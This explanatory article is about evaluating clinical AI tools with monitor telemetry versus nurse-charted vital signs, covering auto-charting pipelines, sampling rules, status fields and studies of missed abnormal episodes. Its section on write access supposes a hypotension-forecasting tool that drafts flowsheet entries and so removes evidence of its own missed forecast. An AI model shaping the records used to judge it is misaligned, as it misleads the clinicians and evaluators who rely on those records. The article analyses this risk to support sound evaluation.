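# Raw device telemetry and charted vital signs as evaluation data for clinical AI

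## What are device telemetry and charted vital signs, and why does the choice matter for testing AI?

Device telemetry is the data that a monitor, ventilator, infusion pump or glucose sensor sends out automatically, before anyone selects or edits it. Charted vital signs are the far smaller number of readings in the patient's electronic health record (EHR). Nurses type some of these readings and accept others from a device, and in some hospitals software now drafts them. The two records can lead a reader to opposite conclusions about whether anything went wrong, even when they cover the same patient over the same hours. Anyone testing a clinical AI tool, such as software that warns of falling blood pressure, therefore has to choose which record to use.

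Evaluators usually use charted vital signs, largely because hospitals keep them. Hospitals seldom capture or archive monitoring data beyond the bedside monitor, according to *MIMIC-IV Waveform Database* (Moody, Hao and colleagues, 2022), an archive of recordings from one Boston hospital's intensive care units.

### The vital signs and the devices

The vital signs are heart rate, respiratory rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and temperature. Clinicians often summarise blood pressure as mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A MAP below 65 mmHg is a common definition of hypotension, or low blood pressure, in adults. Clinicians usually estimate oxygen saturation with a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger, and record the estimate as a percentage called SpO2.

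Most of these readings come from the bedside monitor, which measures heart rate, breathing and SpO2 continuously. It measures blood pressure either at intervals, with an inflating cuff, or continuously, through an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery connected to a pressure sensor.

A ventilator, the machine that breathes for a patient, reports both the settings staff choose and its own measurements. VitalDB, an open dataset of 6,388 operations at Seoul National University Hospital, records the set and measured tidal volume (the size of each breath) separately. An infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, reports its rate and the volume given. The pumps in VitalDB reported these every second, and also reported drug concentrations in the patient's blood, which such pumps calculate from a model rather than measure.

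A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor under the skin. It gives a reading every one to five minutes, while an ordinary ward takes three to five fingerstick tests a day (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026, *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*). The same choice between a dense device record and a sparse chart applies to glucose and ventilator settings, although they are not strictly vital signs.

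### Waveform, numeric and charted value

A waveform is the signal itself, sampled at very short, regular intervals. VitalDB holds arterial pressure waveforms at 500 samples a second. A numeric is a number that the device's software computes from the signal, such as a heart rate, or that the device measures only occasionally, such as a cuff pressure. The main monitor in VitalDB produced numerics every two seconds. Numerics already involve some interpretation, since the software has to find each heartbeat and average over several before it can display a heart rate.

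Research databases often downsample the numerics further. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, which describes a collection of records from American intensive care units, reports that the system collected vital signs once a minute and archived the median of every five minutes. *Predicting tachycardia as a surrogate for instability in the intensive care unit* describes the older MIMIC-II database, which had numerics, an abridged health record and, for some patients, waveforms, all from the same hospital, but this combination is uncommon.

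A charted value is a reading filed in the EHR's flowsheet, a table that arranges vital signs and device settings by time. Most often, a nurse looks at the monitor and records the current values, according to *Development and Comparative Performance of Physiologic Monitoring Strategies in the Emergency Department* (Kim and Jin, 2022). In the children's intensive care units studied in *EHR Sampling Interval Bias Detection and Burden of Blood Pressure Excursions* (Shah, Sanford and colleagues, 2026), mean arterial pressure (MAP) was entered automatically from the arterial line and a nurse verified it. *A Hierarchical Computer Vision Pipeline for Physiological Data Extraction from Bedside Monitors* (2025) reports that values are mostly copied by hand in low- and middle-income countries.

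Mikkelsen (2026), in *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density*, counted the heart rates recorded in the first 24 hours of intensive care. The median stay had 29 in the nurse-charted record and 284 in the monitor record, even after the thinning to five-minute medians. Mikkelsen also points out that an EHR entry reflects the patient's physiology, the clinical response to it, and the process of documentation. A sudden run of entries may mean that the patient got worse, that a nurse became worried, or that a shift ended.

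### Twelve minutes in one night

A hypothetical patient in intensive care has an arterial line. At 02:00 her mean arterial pressure (MAP) is 78, and the nurse charts it. At 02:10 it drops below 65, and it averages 58 for twelve minutes before recovering. The next charted value is 76, at 03:00.

| Record | Entries from 02:10 to 02:22 | Conclusion a reader would draw |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform, 500 samples a second | 360,000 samples | Low pressure for 12 minutes, with the shape of every beat |
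| Numeric, every 2 seconds | 360 values | Low pressure for 12 minutes |
| Five-minute medians | 2 low values, then a normal one | Low pressure for about 10 minutes |
| Flowsheet | None | A stable hour |

(The third median comes out normal because only two of the five minutes from 02:20 were low.)

Both flowsheet entries are correct for the minute they describe, but a reader or program can go wrong by interpolating between them. The case is plausible, since staff in the emergency department that Kim and Jin studied charted only 25.7 per cent of the new episodes of hypotension that the monitors recorded.

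### Four uses of vital signs in an evaluation

Vital signs enter the evaluation of an AI tool in four different roles, and the twelve minutes matter differently in each.

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), the first commercial AI model for predicting hypotension, takes features of the arterial waveform as input and forecasts a MAP below 65 for at least one minute. An evaluator who has only the flowsheet cannot run it. A tool that accepts charted values will run, but for the invented patient it receives only 78 and then 76, so it cannot react to what happened in between. But denser data do not guarantee a sound test. The review *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* reports concerns that HPI's developers used information about the outcome to select the training data, so that the model mostly learned to follow the current MAP and its measured performance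 was artificially high. In one study of 100 surgical patients, the rank correlation between the index and the simultaneous MAP was 0.99.

A label is the record of what happened to the patient, against which the evaluator scores the model's output. In *Dynamic machine-learning model for early prediction of intraoperative hypotension*, Long, Ye and colleagues (2026) arranged records from two Chinese hospitals on a five-minute grid and used models to predict at each point whether mean arterial pressure (MAP) would be below 65 mmHg at the next. Recent MAP readings were among the inputs, so the same record supplied both an input and the label. In the second hospital, the best model reached an area under the curve of 0.894, which means that it ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one about 89 per cent of the time.

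On a grid like that, the invented patient is low at 02:10, 02:15 and 02:20, so a warning at 02:05 is correct. Her hourly flowsheet shows no episode, so if the labels come from it, the same warning counts as a false alarm and a tool that never warns gets a perfect score for the hour. Shah and colleagues therefore treat irregular charting as a source of label error.

Blood pressure data can also serve as the outcome of a trial. *Effectiveness of hypotension prediction index software in reducing intraoperative hypotension* (Pilakouta Depaskouale, Archonta and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Athens that randomised patients to spine surgery with or without guidance from the hypotension prediction index (HPI) and analysed 77 of them. The main outcome was the time-weighted average of hypotension, which is the depth below 65 mmHg added up over time and divided by the length of the operation.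 The median was 0.10 mmHg with HPI and 0.15 mmHg without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). However, the median total time in hypotension was lower with HPI, at 4 minutes compared with 11.2.

For the invented patient, the same calculation with the monitor data is 7 mmHg times 12 minutes, divided by 60 minutes, which gives 1.4 mmHg for the hour. With the charted data, the result is zero. The Athens team took its pressures from the monitoring platform that also runs the HPI software. A drawback of such dense data is that technical faults can prevent their collection, and the team had to exclude eight patients for this reason.

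**As a hospital quality measure.** The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public insurance for older people, compares death rates across hospitals and adjusts for how ill patients were on arrival. Under CMS's *Core Clinical Data Elements*, the data specification for its hospital-wide mortality measure, hospitals extract the first heart rate, systolic blood pressure, oxygen saturation and temperature from the EHR, and CMS links them to billing claims. Only first readings are used, so vital signs from an episode on the third night of a stay never enter the calculation, whichever record they come from. A low first blood pressure will generally make a patient look sicker, which raises the number of deaths CMS expects and makes the hospital's performance look better. From the 2028 payment year, hospitals need to send data for only 70 per cent of discharges,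 with up to two vital signs missing, according to Quality Reporting Center's *HIQR Summary of FY 2026 Final Rule Program Changes* (2026). A hospital that introduces an AI tool may well cite such a measure as evidence that the tool works.

### Write access to the evaluation data

A measure is useful evidence only while it tracks the outcome people care about. Doctors care about a MAP of 65 because that pressure supplies the kidneys, heart and brain. Once the person or system being judged can move the measure by some other route, a good score no longer shows that the outcome is good. Economists call a version of this Goodhart's law, and it can happen without any dishonesty. In a pilot trial of 150 patients by Habicher and colleagues, summarised in *Year in Review 2025*, care guided by HPI shortened the time below 65 mmHg. Kidney injury was no rarer, however, occurring in five of 75 patients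 with HPI and three of 71 without. Eight cases are too few to rule out a benefit, but they show why a better blood pressure figure cannot simply be treated as a substitute for a better recovery.

In that trial, the tool influenced the measure by affecting patients through their treatment, which is what a hospital buys it to do. A different problem arises when the tool can influence the record directly. A tool has write access to its own evaluation data when it can create, change, select or withhold entries later used to judge it.

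Suppose the software that forecasts hypotension for the invented patient also drafts her flowsheet, proposing the median MAP for each hour. From 02:00 to 03:00, 48 of 60 minutes were normal, so the median is normal too. The nurse accepts the number because it is plausible and matches the monitor in front of her. If the software failed to forecast the episode, its flowsheet entry has now removed the evidence of the miss, even though no one designed it to do so and the median is a fair summary of the hour. Human approval gives some protection against wrong values, but much less against accurate values that leave something out.

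A predictor can share a data source with the outcome without having write access to the outcome data. In the Athens trial, one platform ran the predictor and supplied the outcome. That is a reason for care, but the HPI software computes its index from the pressure wave, and the same platform recorded the pressures in both groups. The concern would be much more serious if the predictor could also decide which pressures the platform stored.

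### Two meanings of "validation"

The word "validated" can hide this problem, because clinicians and model developers use it for unrelated things. In *The epidemiology of intensive care unit-acquired hyponatraemia and hypernatraemia*, nursing or respiratory therapy staff "validated" device data at least once an hour by judging how representative and plausible they were. This is chart validation, in which a clinician accepts a reading into the chart. Long and colleagues use "external validation" to mean that they tested a finished model on patients from another hospital.

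A model can therefore pass its test in a second hospital even though the readings in both hospitals are poor. A nurse's careful acceptance of every reading doesn't show whether the model works either. The hourly check also tends to leave out brief changes, because a reading that is "representative" of an hour is almost by definition not a brief departure from it, so a conscientious nurse at 03:00 has good reason to file 76.

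### Neither record is the truth about the patient

Neither the monitor nor the chart is a fully reliable record of the patient. The monitor tables in the eICU database were archived "with no human verification", and devices produce artefacts, which are readings that do not reflect the patient's body. For instance, the pressure reading can jump when a nurse draws blood from an arterial line. Partly for this reason, Shah and colleagues removed sudden changes of more than 10 mmHg that lasted less than 300 seconds. The invented patient's twelve minutes of low pressure would pass that filter but could still be false, since a pressure sensor placed too high relative to the heart reads low for as long as it stays there.

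Monitor readings are sometimes recorded under the wrong patient. Staff have to admit and discharge each patient on the monitor by hand, and Moody and colleagues found that a monitor sometimes stayed active after a patient had left, so that two patients shared one identifier. Glucose sensor readings also call for caution. The intensive care protocol in *Association of continuous glucose monitoring with in-hospital adverse outcomes* required staff to confirm the reading with a blood test before changing treatment if the patient was in shock or they suspected a sensor fault.

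The chart can benefit from a nurse's observations at the bedside. The nurse may have left out the low numbers after seeing that the patient was awake and warm and that the line had kinked, or may have been in the next room when they occurred. The flowsheet looks the same in either case, so determining what happened at 02:10 requires other evidence, such as a cuff pressure taken at 02:15, the shape of the pressure wave, or a dose of a blood-pressure drug in the pump's log at 02:18.

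## How does a reading get from the sensor into the chart?

In hospitals with auto-charting, software carries readings from the bedside device to the flowsheet, but a nurse usually has to accept them before they become part of the patient's record. HealthExec's conference report *AAMI* describes this process at the University of California Davis Medical Center in 2010. Each bedside monitor sent its data to a central station, where staff can watch many patients at once. Every minute, the central station sent data to an interface engine, software that passes messages between hospital systems. Epic, the hospital's EHR, held the readings and added them to the flowsheet and the legal medical record only after a nurse validated them.

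Hospitals differ in the details and in the order of the steps, but the route generally looks like this:

| Step | What can happen to a reading | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | It slips, or picks up movement | Bedside staff |
| Monitor's own processing | Averaging smooths out short changes | Manufacturer, and staff who choose the settings |
| Central station or gateway | A network fault delays or loses it | Clinical engineers |
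| Interface message | Details about the device drop out, or the time is wrong | Interface analysts |
| Device-to-patient matching | It goes to the wrong chart, or to none | Nurses |
| Holding area | It expires before anyone accepts it | EHR administrators |
| Sampling rule | One number replaces many | Vendor, hospital IT staff, sometimes nurses |
| Chart validation | Someone skips, clears or swaps it | Nurses |
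| Filing | Someone corrects or withdraws it later | Staff with editing rights |
| Research copy | Further averaging, missing tables, misleading labels | Data managers and researchers |

### From the sensor to the interface message

Even the earliest message usually contains a numeric that the monitor has already processed, rather than the signal itself. The *Point-of-Care Device Implementation Guide* from HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health data, describes what happens next. Acute-care devices most often report through PCD-01, a message type in version 2 of the HL7 standard. PCD-01 builds on IEEE 11073, a family of standards that describes a device as a tree. The whole monitor is at the top, followed by modules, such as the one for blood pressure, then channels, then individual measurements. Each level has its own details, which can include a serial number, settings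 and whether that part is on standby.

Flowsheets show very little of this path. That is fine for patient care, but it makes faults hard to trace. For example, a blood pressure module can be moved from one monitor to another. If the module reads low, the error moves with it, and flowsheet entries that name only the monitor don't reveal the pattern. Gaps are also ambiguous, because the module might have been on standby, unplugged, or working normally while nobody charted its readings.

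Time stamps can also go wrong. IHE-Europe (2016), part of an organisation that tests whether health IT systems work together, lists a shared time source as a requirement for every system that sends device data under the PCD profile. Northern Light Health, a hospital group in Maine that uses the Cerner EHR, still has nurses check that the connectivity box at the bedside shows the same time as the computer, and restart the box if it doesn't (*Cerner Millennium Enhanced Patient2Device Association*, 2024).

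A clock error of a few minutes is harmless for most care, but it can reverse the result of a test. Suppose an AI tool correctly warns of low pressure at 02:05 and the pressure falls at 02:10. If the clock in the box is six minutes slow, the fall is stamped 02:04 and the warning appears to come after it.

Messages can disappear altogether. Ted Cohen, who managed clinical engineering at UC Davis, pointed out that one failure on the hospital's shared network hardware could bring down many systems. One way to check the link is to film the monitors and compare their screens with what the database stored at the same time. Mathieu, Brossier and colleagues did this in a Montreal children's unit, filming every monitor for 30 seconds a day and checking 3,279 values over 95 patient-days (*Creating a high resolution electronic database in the pediatric intensive care unit*, 2018). This check covers only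 the path from the screen to the database. It would miss an error inside the monitor, because the same wrong value would appear in both places.

### Matching the device to the patient

The readings do not identify the patient, so staff have to link each device to a chart. At Jefferson County Health Center, a small US hospital that uses Epic, staff had to do this twice, according to the hospital's training note *Nihon Kohden* (2020). They typed the patient's record number into the central station and checked the name that came up, and they linked the monitor to the chart in Epic before attaching the patient. Without the Epic link, no data arrived. If they forgot to unlink the monitor at discharge, the previous patient's vital signs could come through when staff attached the next patient.

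Northern Light Health uses barcodes to link monitors to patients' charts. Nurses scan the monitor at admission, verify the link at the start of every shift and break it when the patient leaves. This removes some typing errors, but each barcode belongs to a particular cord, so if staff mix up the cords, the patient's chart receives readings from a different room. A patient can also be linked to several monitors at once, and nurses have to remove the links that don't belong.

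A nurse who attached the monitor before scanning its barcode can back-date the link to recover the earlier readings, which is probably often useful in emergencies, when scanning has to wait. But the start time then depends on someone's memory, and a time that is too early could bring in the previous patient's readings unless the software prevents it. The barcode system does not work with loaned or transport monitors. If a patient becomes unstable on the way to imaging, the device readings an evaluator would want to see may therefore be missing.

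Readings charted under the wrong patient are among the hardest errors to find afterwards. They are real measurements of another person, so they pass any check for impossible values. An evaluator has a better chance of catching them by comparing the times a device was linked to a patient with the times that patient occupied the bed. This is only possible if the hospital keeps a log of the links.

### The holding area

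After the match, readings typically wait in a holding area until someone accepts them. Jefferson County Health Center warned its nurses that vital signs they did not validate would disappear after 72 hours. Under this rule, a detailed record can be lost without anyone deciding that it was wrong. It is unclear whether Epic or the hospital chose the 72-hour limit, and other hospitals that use Epic may keep readings longer.

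Under such a rule, the invented patient's low pressures from 02:10 to 02:22 would stay in the holding area for three days. If the nurse had accepted only the 02:00 and 03:00 columns, investigators who started a week later would find only those two normal values. To use the rest, the hospital would have to copy it elsewhere within the three days, so it would need to plan the evaluation before the patients arrive.

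Doctors may act on readings that never enter the permanent record. Doctors at the University of Mississippi Medical Center could see validated and unvalidated readings together in the flowsheet, according to the center's *Epic's vital sign capture saves caregiver time* (2017). If a hospital combined that display with a 72-hour limit, a chart could show a dose of a blood-pressure drug without the low reading that explains it. An evaluator might then conclude that the treatment was unnecessary.

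Some systems do not store unaccepted readings. *Curation of an intensive care research dataset from routinely collected patient data* describes a British hospital trust where fields fill automatically from the monitor, but the system stores a value only once a nurse confirms that it is representative. The curators consider such fields valid when recorded but subject to missing values. This is reasonable for the stored values, but the missing ones are unlikely to be a random sample, since a brief change is seldom representative.

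### The sampling rule

A monitor produces a number every second or two, while a flowsheet may have one column an hour. Some rule therefore has to pick or calculate the number for each column. Suppose that the invented patient's pressure dips again around 04:00, and that at 04:04 a nurse flushes the arterial line, which causes a falsely high reading. The MAP, minute by minute, is:

| 03:55 | 03:56 | 03:57 | 03:58 | 03:59 | 04:00 | 04:01 | 04:02 | 04:03 | 04:04 |
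|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 58 | 57 | 60 | 68 | 74 | 120 |

The number in the chart depends on the rule:

| Rule | Charted MAP |
|---|---|
| Last value | 120 |
| Mean | 71 |
| Geometric mean | 69 |
| Median | 67 |
| Value nearest to the hour | 57 |

The pressure was below 65 for four of the ten minutes, but only one rule gives a low value, and only because the dip happened to fall on the hour. The last value is the artefact. The median is most robust to the flush. If the final reading had been a normal 76 instead of 120, the median would still be 67, while the mean would be 66 instead of 71. However, the median also removes short real episodes because, like short artefacts, they fill too little of the interval.

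Taking the value nearest to the hour misses most short episodes, but the share of such values below 65 is still a fair estimate of the share of time that patients spent below 65, as long as low pressure is no more likely on the hour than at other times. Hourly medians don't give a fair estimate. If every patient's pressure dipped below 65 for ten minutes each hour, the hourly medians would show no low pressure.

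At one community hospital, two monitoring products sent readings to the same EHR under different rules. One sent the geometric mean of the readings over an interval, which gives less weight to very high values than an ordinary average does. The other sent the most recent value from the 30 seconds before transmission. For the series above, one product would have charted 69 and the other 120. The hospital's analysts, nurses and doctors knew about the difference and reassured the larger health system, which then allowed both products to stay.

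A difference like that may not matter much to a nurse who can see the patient. It matters more for an AI tool that takes charted values as input, since the tool could appear to work better on one ward than another only because the wards use different monitors. An evaluator might mistakenly attribute the gap to differences between the patients.

Nurses can also set the interval at the bedside. Jefferson County Health Center told its nurses never to set it above one minute, because the system could lose a blood pressure or other timed event if the device's timing did not fit the interval. One missed transmission from a cuff may remove the only blood pressure for that half hour.

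### Chart validation and filing

Auto-charting fixes some problems with manual entry. Before the University of Mississippi Medical Center introduced it, nurses in the newborn intensive care unit typed in vital signs as often as every half hour, and one of their managers said it was easy to flip digits without noticing. With the new system, nurses looked at the numbers and clicked "validate".

Nurses could also decide not to chart a reading. The same manager gave the example of a crying baby with a fast heart rate, which a nurse might leave out because it was "not truly accurate". The baby's heart really is beating that fast, but the nurse judges that the rate has little to do with the baby's illness. Leaving it out is sensible charting, but crying babies are also an obvious source of false alarms. An alarm tool tested on charts that omit these readings will probably look better than it would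 at the bedside.

At Northern Light Health, nurses can change a reading before they sign it. They open a time column, preview the values and clear any that are wrong, such as a heart rate of zero. They can also choose "Different Acquired Result" and replace the original with another reading from a list of recent ones. This is a good way to deal with a loose sensor, but the charted value is then one a nurse chose rather than a reading taken at a fixed moment, even though both came from the same monitor. Other entries in the same flowsheet don't come from a device link. For one model of ventilator, nurses have to chart everything by hand.

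Nurses at UC Davis validated more than 500 million entries from over 500 devices in 2010. Very roughly, that is 2,700 entries per device per day, or ten vital signs every five minutes. Nobody can consider each number at that rate, so nurses presumably validated most of them in batches. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a nurse's validation whether anyone thought about the reading.

### Status fields and audit trails

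Electronic records attach a status to each result, which might seem to solve the problem of tracking edits. In FHIR, HL7's newer standard, an entry for a single measurement is Observation. HL7's *CodeSystem observation-status* (2025), from a draft of FHIR's next version, defines the main values:

- **Preliminary** means that the data may be incomplete or unverified.
- **Final** means that the observation is complete and needs no further action.
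- **Amended** means that someone has modified the observation since it became final. "Corrected" is a subtype for fixing an error.
- **Entered in error** means that someone has withdrawn an observation after its release.

If a nurse files 87 and later changes it to 78, the status "corrected" indicates to other systems that the number changed, but not what it was before. Recovering the 87 requires either a stored earlier version or an audit trail (the EHR's log of who did what and when) that includes previous values.

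Edits made before filing are harder to see. If a nurse changes a 58 to a 76 and then signs, the first filed version is 76, and its status can correctly be "final" because nobody has changed it since. The same would be true if software had suggested the 76. Readings that expire in the holding area leave no filed entry, so they have no status, and an EHR audit trail cannot recover a value that the sampling rule never passed on.

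"Final" does not show that a nurse accepted the reading, either. For devices that people use at home, HL7's *Personal Health Device Implementation Guide* sets the status to "final" unless the device marks the measurement as preliminary. HL7's guide for hospital devices includes an example cuff pressure that also has the status "final". In such cases the word may mean only that the device has finished measuring. An evaluator who selects "final" readings to get nurse-approved ones could therefore also include readings that no nurse approved.

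Devices can send their own quality flags, for example to mark a reading as invalid, questionable or test data. FHIR stores these flags outside the status field, as HL7 explains in the hospital guide, so an export of only the value, time and status would omit them. One flag, "validated-data", is converted by FHIR into a label for reliable data. This gives "validated" a third meaning, in addition to those used by clinicians and model developers.

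More information can disappear when hospitals convert older messages to FHIR. Version 2 of the HL7 standard lists separate codes for results entered but not verified and for verified results. A draft conversion table from HL7 (2024) has no FHIR status for either. It also converts both the code for a deleted result and the code for one posted as wrong, for instance because it belonged to another patient, to "entered in error". A hospital can keep these distinctions in Provenance, a separate FHIR record of who signed something and when, but someone has to set that up and include it in the export.

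### The copy that researchers use

Researchers mostly work with a copy of hospital data, and making that copy involves further choices. The eICU database is useful here because it holds both a monitor record and a nurse-charted record for many stays.

The monitor record is mainly in a table called vitalPeriodic, which holds five-minute medians. These medians were generally calculated from one-minute averages, according to MIT Lab for Computational Physiology's *vitalPeriodic*. Judging by its name in the lab's *Overview of the eICU data*, the source table already had five-minute resolution, so the one-minute averages were probably gone before the research copy was made.

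Because this table records the median of five one-minute averages, a drop that fills only one or two of those averages can never bring the recorded value below the threshold. A three-minute drop appears in the table for three of its five possible starting minutes, a four-minute drop appears for four of the five, and a drop of five minutes or more always appears. The table therefore cannot supply labels for the one-minute drops that the Hypotension Prediction Index is meant to predict.

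The charted record is in a table called nurseCharting. Staff can type entries directly, or entries can come through an interface from the hospital's own EHR, according to MIT Lab for Computational Physiology's *nurseCharting*. Each entry has a chart time, when the measurement applied, and an entry time, when staff verified it, according to *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*.

The gap between chart time and entry time matters for testing AI. If a nurse verifies the 03:00 pressure at 03:40, a tool that reads only the validated chart could not have used it at 03:10. An evaluator who feeds in values by chart time would give the tool readings before they were available in real use, and its warnings would look earlier than they could have been. Feeding in values by entry time avoids this.

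The monitor table has more frequent readings than the nurse's table, but it has temperatures for only about 10 per cent of patients because it captures them only from a continuous probe. Its saO2 column holds SpO2 from the pulse oximeter, although the name usually refers to a blood test.

Mikkelsen compared the two tables for 117,572 stays and found almost no relationship between the number of monitor heart rates and the number of charted ones (rank correlation 0.024). Monitors record at a fixed pace, so most stays had between 272 and 287 monitor entries in the first day however ill the patient was, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The result doesn't mean that the heart rates themselves disagreed, but it does show that a stay with few charted values wasn't necessarily poorly monitored.

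The copy may also be incomplete. In eight of 68 hospitals, the median stay had fewer than 12 nurse-charted heart rates in 24 hours, and in three of those eight, the median was only three. Mikkelsen thinks it more likely that these hospitals sent only part of their charting to the database than that their nurses charted so rarely, but the data cannot show which is true. The database's developers used checksums to confirm that the files reached MIT unchanged, but checksums cannot detect data that a hospital never sent.

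Searching a chart by label can also return entries that aren't measurements. In MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, Mikkelsen found that a search for heart rate items also returned the upper and lower alarm limits set by staff. Including these raised the average number of heart rate entries per stay from 25.9 to 31.5. More than half of the alarm entries were from the hours beginning at midnight, 08:00 and 20:00, which fits with checks at shift changes. An evaluator who used the values from such a search could mistake an alarm limit of 120 for a heart rate of 120 and wrongly record that the patient had a fast heart rate.

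A hospital can avoid many of these losses by copying data directly from the monitors. Amsterdam UMC's research database, AmsterdamUMCdb, covers 23,106 intensive care admissions from 2003 to 2016, and *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure* used it to build a model of mortality. *From intensive care monitors to cloud environments* describes how the hospital has since sent monitor signals to a cloud archive, in which each row holds 5.12 seconds of data. The intensive care unit had 9,716 admissions between June 2021 and June 2023. A reading that a nurse chose not to chart would still be in an archive like this, but it could be stored under the wrong name if the monitor was linked to the wrong patient.

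## How far do charted vital signs differ from what the monitor recorded?

A charted vital sign is usually close to what the monitor showed at the time, but studies comparing the two records find that half or more of the abnormal episodes on the monitor are never charted. Four causes could contribute. Staff may chart too seldom to catch short episodes, chart more often at some times than at others, or round or tone down unusual numbers, and the two records' clocks may be out of sync. The remedy depends on the cause, because charting twice as often would catch more episodes but would not correct a slow clock.

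### Abnormal episodes missing from the chart

Kim and Jin compared charted vital signs with monitor recordings for 25,751 visits to monitored beds in Stanford's emergency department between August 2020 and December 2021. The median visit lasted almost five and a half hours and had four charted sets of vital signs.

They used two measures. Coverage is the share of one-minute monitor readings that lie close to the latest charted value, where "close" means within 5 beats a minute for heart rate, 3 breaths a minute for respiratory rate, 6 mmHg for MAP and 2 percentage points for SpO2. Average coverage was 78 per cent for SpO2 but only 52 or 53 per cent for the other three. Capture is the share of new abnormal episodes on the monitor that staff went on to chart:

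| New abnormality on the monitor | Visits affected | Share charted | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above 100 | 3,888 | 16.5% | 37 minutes |
| Heart rate below 60 | 3,192 | 29.3% | 54 minutes |
| MAP below 65 mmHg | 1,417 | 25.7% | 15 minutes |
| SpO2 below 95% | 10,346 | 13.3% | 67 minutes |

These capture rates probably make the charting look worse than it was. An episode had no minimum length, and some thresholds were mild. A single minute with an average SpO2 of 94 per cent counted as low oxygen, and 40.2 per cent of visits had at least one such minute. A nurse who sees 94 and then 97 has little reason to write down the 94. Kim and Jin acknowledge that many episodes were probably too short to matter and that some were false alarms.

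But the definition could also overstate capture, because it counted any later charted value with the same abnormality. If a patient's SpO2 dipped at noon and again at two o'clock, and a nurse charted only the second dip, the first still counted as captured. This may partly explain the long delays. The sample was also selective. Only a third of the 77,575 visits to monitored beds had all the necessary vital signs in both records, and these patients were older and more urgently ill than the rest.

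In *Acute vital signs changes are underrepresented by a conventional electronic health record*, Lowry, Futterman and Gazit (2022) studied 857 children in the first 72 hours after admission to a cardiac intensive care unit following surgery. They counted significant departures from a child's baseline that lasted between 3 and 60 minutes. The chart lacked 48 per cent of these episodes for heart rate, 50 per cent for respiratory rate, 54 per cent for SpO2 and 58 per cent for systolic blood pressure. This gap is smaller than at Stanford. The three-minute minimum may not be the only reason, because intensive care nurses also tend to chart more often than emergency nurses.

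Lowry and colleagues also found 329 physiologically implausible events, most likely caused by device or operator error. Of these, 104 were in the chart, so charted records can still contain artefacts.

### Averages that agree

Studies that compare typical values rather than episodes mostly find good agreement between the chart and the monitor. In *Variations among Electronic Health Record and Physiologic Streaming Vital Signs*, Dziorny, Lindell and colleagues (2022) studied 539 patients with severe sepsis in a Philadelphia children's hospital, where the monitors sent a value about every five seconds. They compared each charted value with the monitor's average over the 20 minutes on either side. On average, the charted heart rate was 0.3 beats a minute lower, the arterial pressure 0.8 mmHg lower and the SpO2 0.2 points higher.

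The same two records disagreed much more about how long patients spent outside the normal range. These are the medians across stays in a bed:

| Abnormality (limits vary with age, except for SpO2) | Share of time, chart | Share of time, monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SpO2 below 90% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Low arterial pressure | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Fast heart rate | 10.7% | 13.5% |
| Fast breathing | 23.0% | 34.9% |

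A charted value can be close to the hourly average and still miss a brief desaturation. If a child's SpO2 is 97 for 58 minutes and 86 for two, the hourly average is 96.6, almost the same as a charted 97. But the monitor recorded SpO2 below 90 for 3.3 per cent of the hour, while the chart shows zero.

*Comparison of health record vitals and continuously acquired vitals data* reports the same pattern for pressure inside the skull in 40 patients with critical brain conditions. Mean pressure did not differ significantly between the nurses' entries and the continuous data, but the latter contained significantly more episodes above the treatment limit of 20 mmHg. Intensive care staff who viewed three-hour graphs from each source judged patients to be less well controlled in the continuous graphs.

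Nurses in another neurocritical care unit also charted values close to the monitor's. Of 31,145 systolic pressures, 7.5 per cent differed from the monitor by more than 20 mmHg, and of 67,097 SpO2 values, fewer than 1 per cent differed by more than 10 percentage points. The monitor's waveforms were more abnormal around the large differences, so some of those differences may have been the monitor's error rather than the nurse's. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Rogerson, 2026) matched charted and monitor records in time in Indianapolis and found that five of eight charted vital signs were within 10 per cent of the monitor.

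For an AI tool that needs only a patient's usual heart rate, charted values may therefore do.

In Philadelphia, every bed stay had at least some charted vital signs, but 15.5 per cent had no monitor data. The hospital's messaging interface had failed for long periods, and nobody noticed because no working system depended on the data.

### Sparse sampling

Checking vital signs every four hours gives a one in four chance of catching an abnormal episode that lasts an hour, and a one in sixteen chance of catching one that lasts 15 minutes. Sparse sampling alone should therefore miss most abnormal episodes on ordinary wards.

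Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, summarise earlier research on surgical patients who wore continuous monitors whose readings were hidden from their clinicians. Nurses making four-hourly checks missed more than 90 per cent of episodes in which SpO2 stayed below 90 per cent for an hour. Checks at that interval would miss about 75 per cent of such episodes by chance, so something else probably contributed. A nurse may wake a patient, who then breathes more deeply, or may wait for the number to settle before writing it down.

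The nurses' checks seem to have done better with blood pressure. One patient in ten had a MAP below 65 mmHg for at least 15 continuous minutes, and the four-hourly checks missed this in half of those patients. Checks that far apart would miss a single 15-minute episode much more than half the time, so many of these patients presumably had longer or repeated episodes.

It is less clear how much it harms patients when nurses miss such episodes. In their own trial, Khanna and colleagues gave 798 surgical patients continuous monitors and either showed the readings to the nurses or hid them. Over 48 hours, the median time with SpO2 below 90 per cent was 71 minutes when nurses could see the readings and 104 minutes when they could not. Time with low blood pressure, transfers to intensive care and deaths did not differ significantly, though with only 11 deaths the trial could not have detected a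 modest effect on mortality.

Kim and Jin ran simulations that help to separate the effect of how often staff chart from the effect of when they chart. Under the most successful rule that a hospital could follow, staff copy the monitor's values every 80 minutes while the patient is stable, and after 40 minutes if any vital sign has moved outside the band used to define coverage. This produces almost the same number of entries per visit as the nurses made (4.4 compared with 4.5), but would have raised the capture of low blood pressure from 25.7 to about 36 per cent, and of low SpO2 from 13.3 to about 30 per cent.

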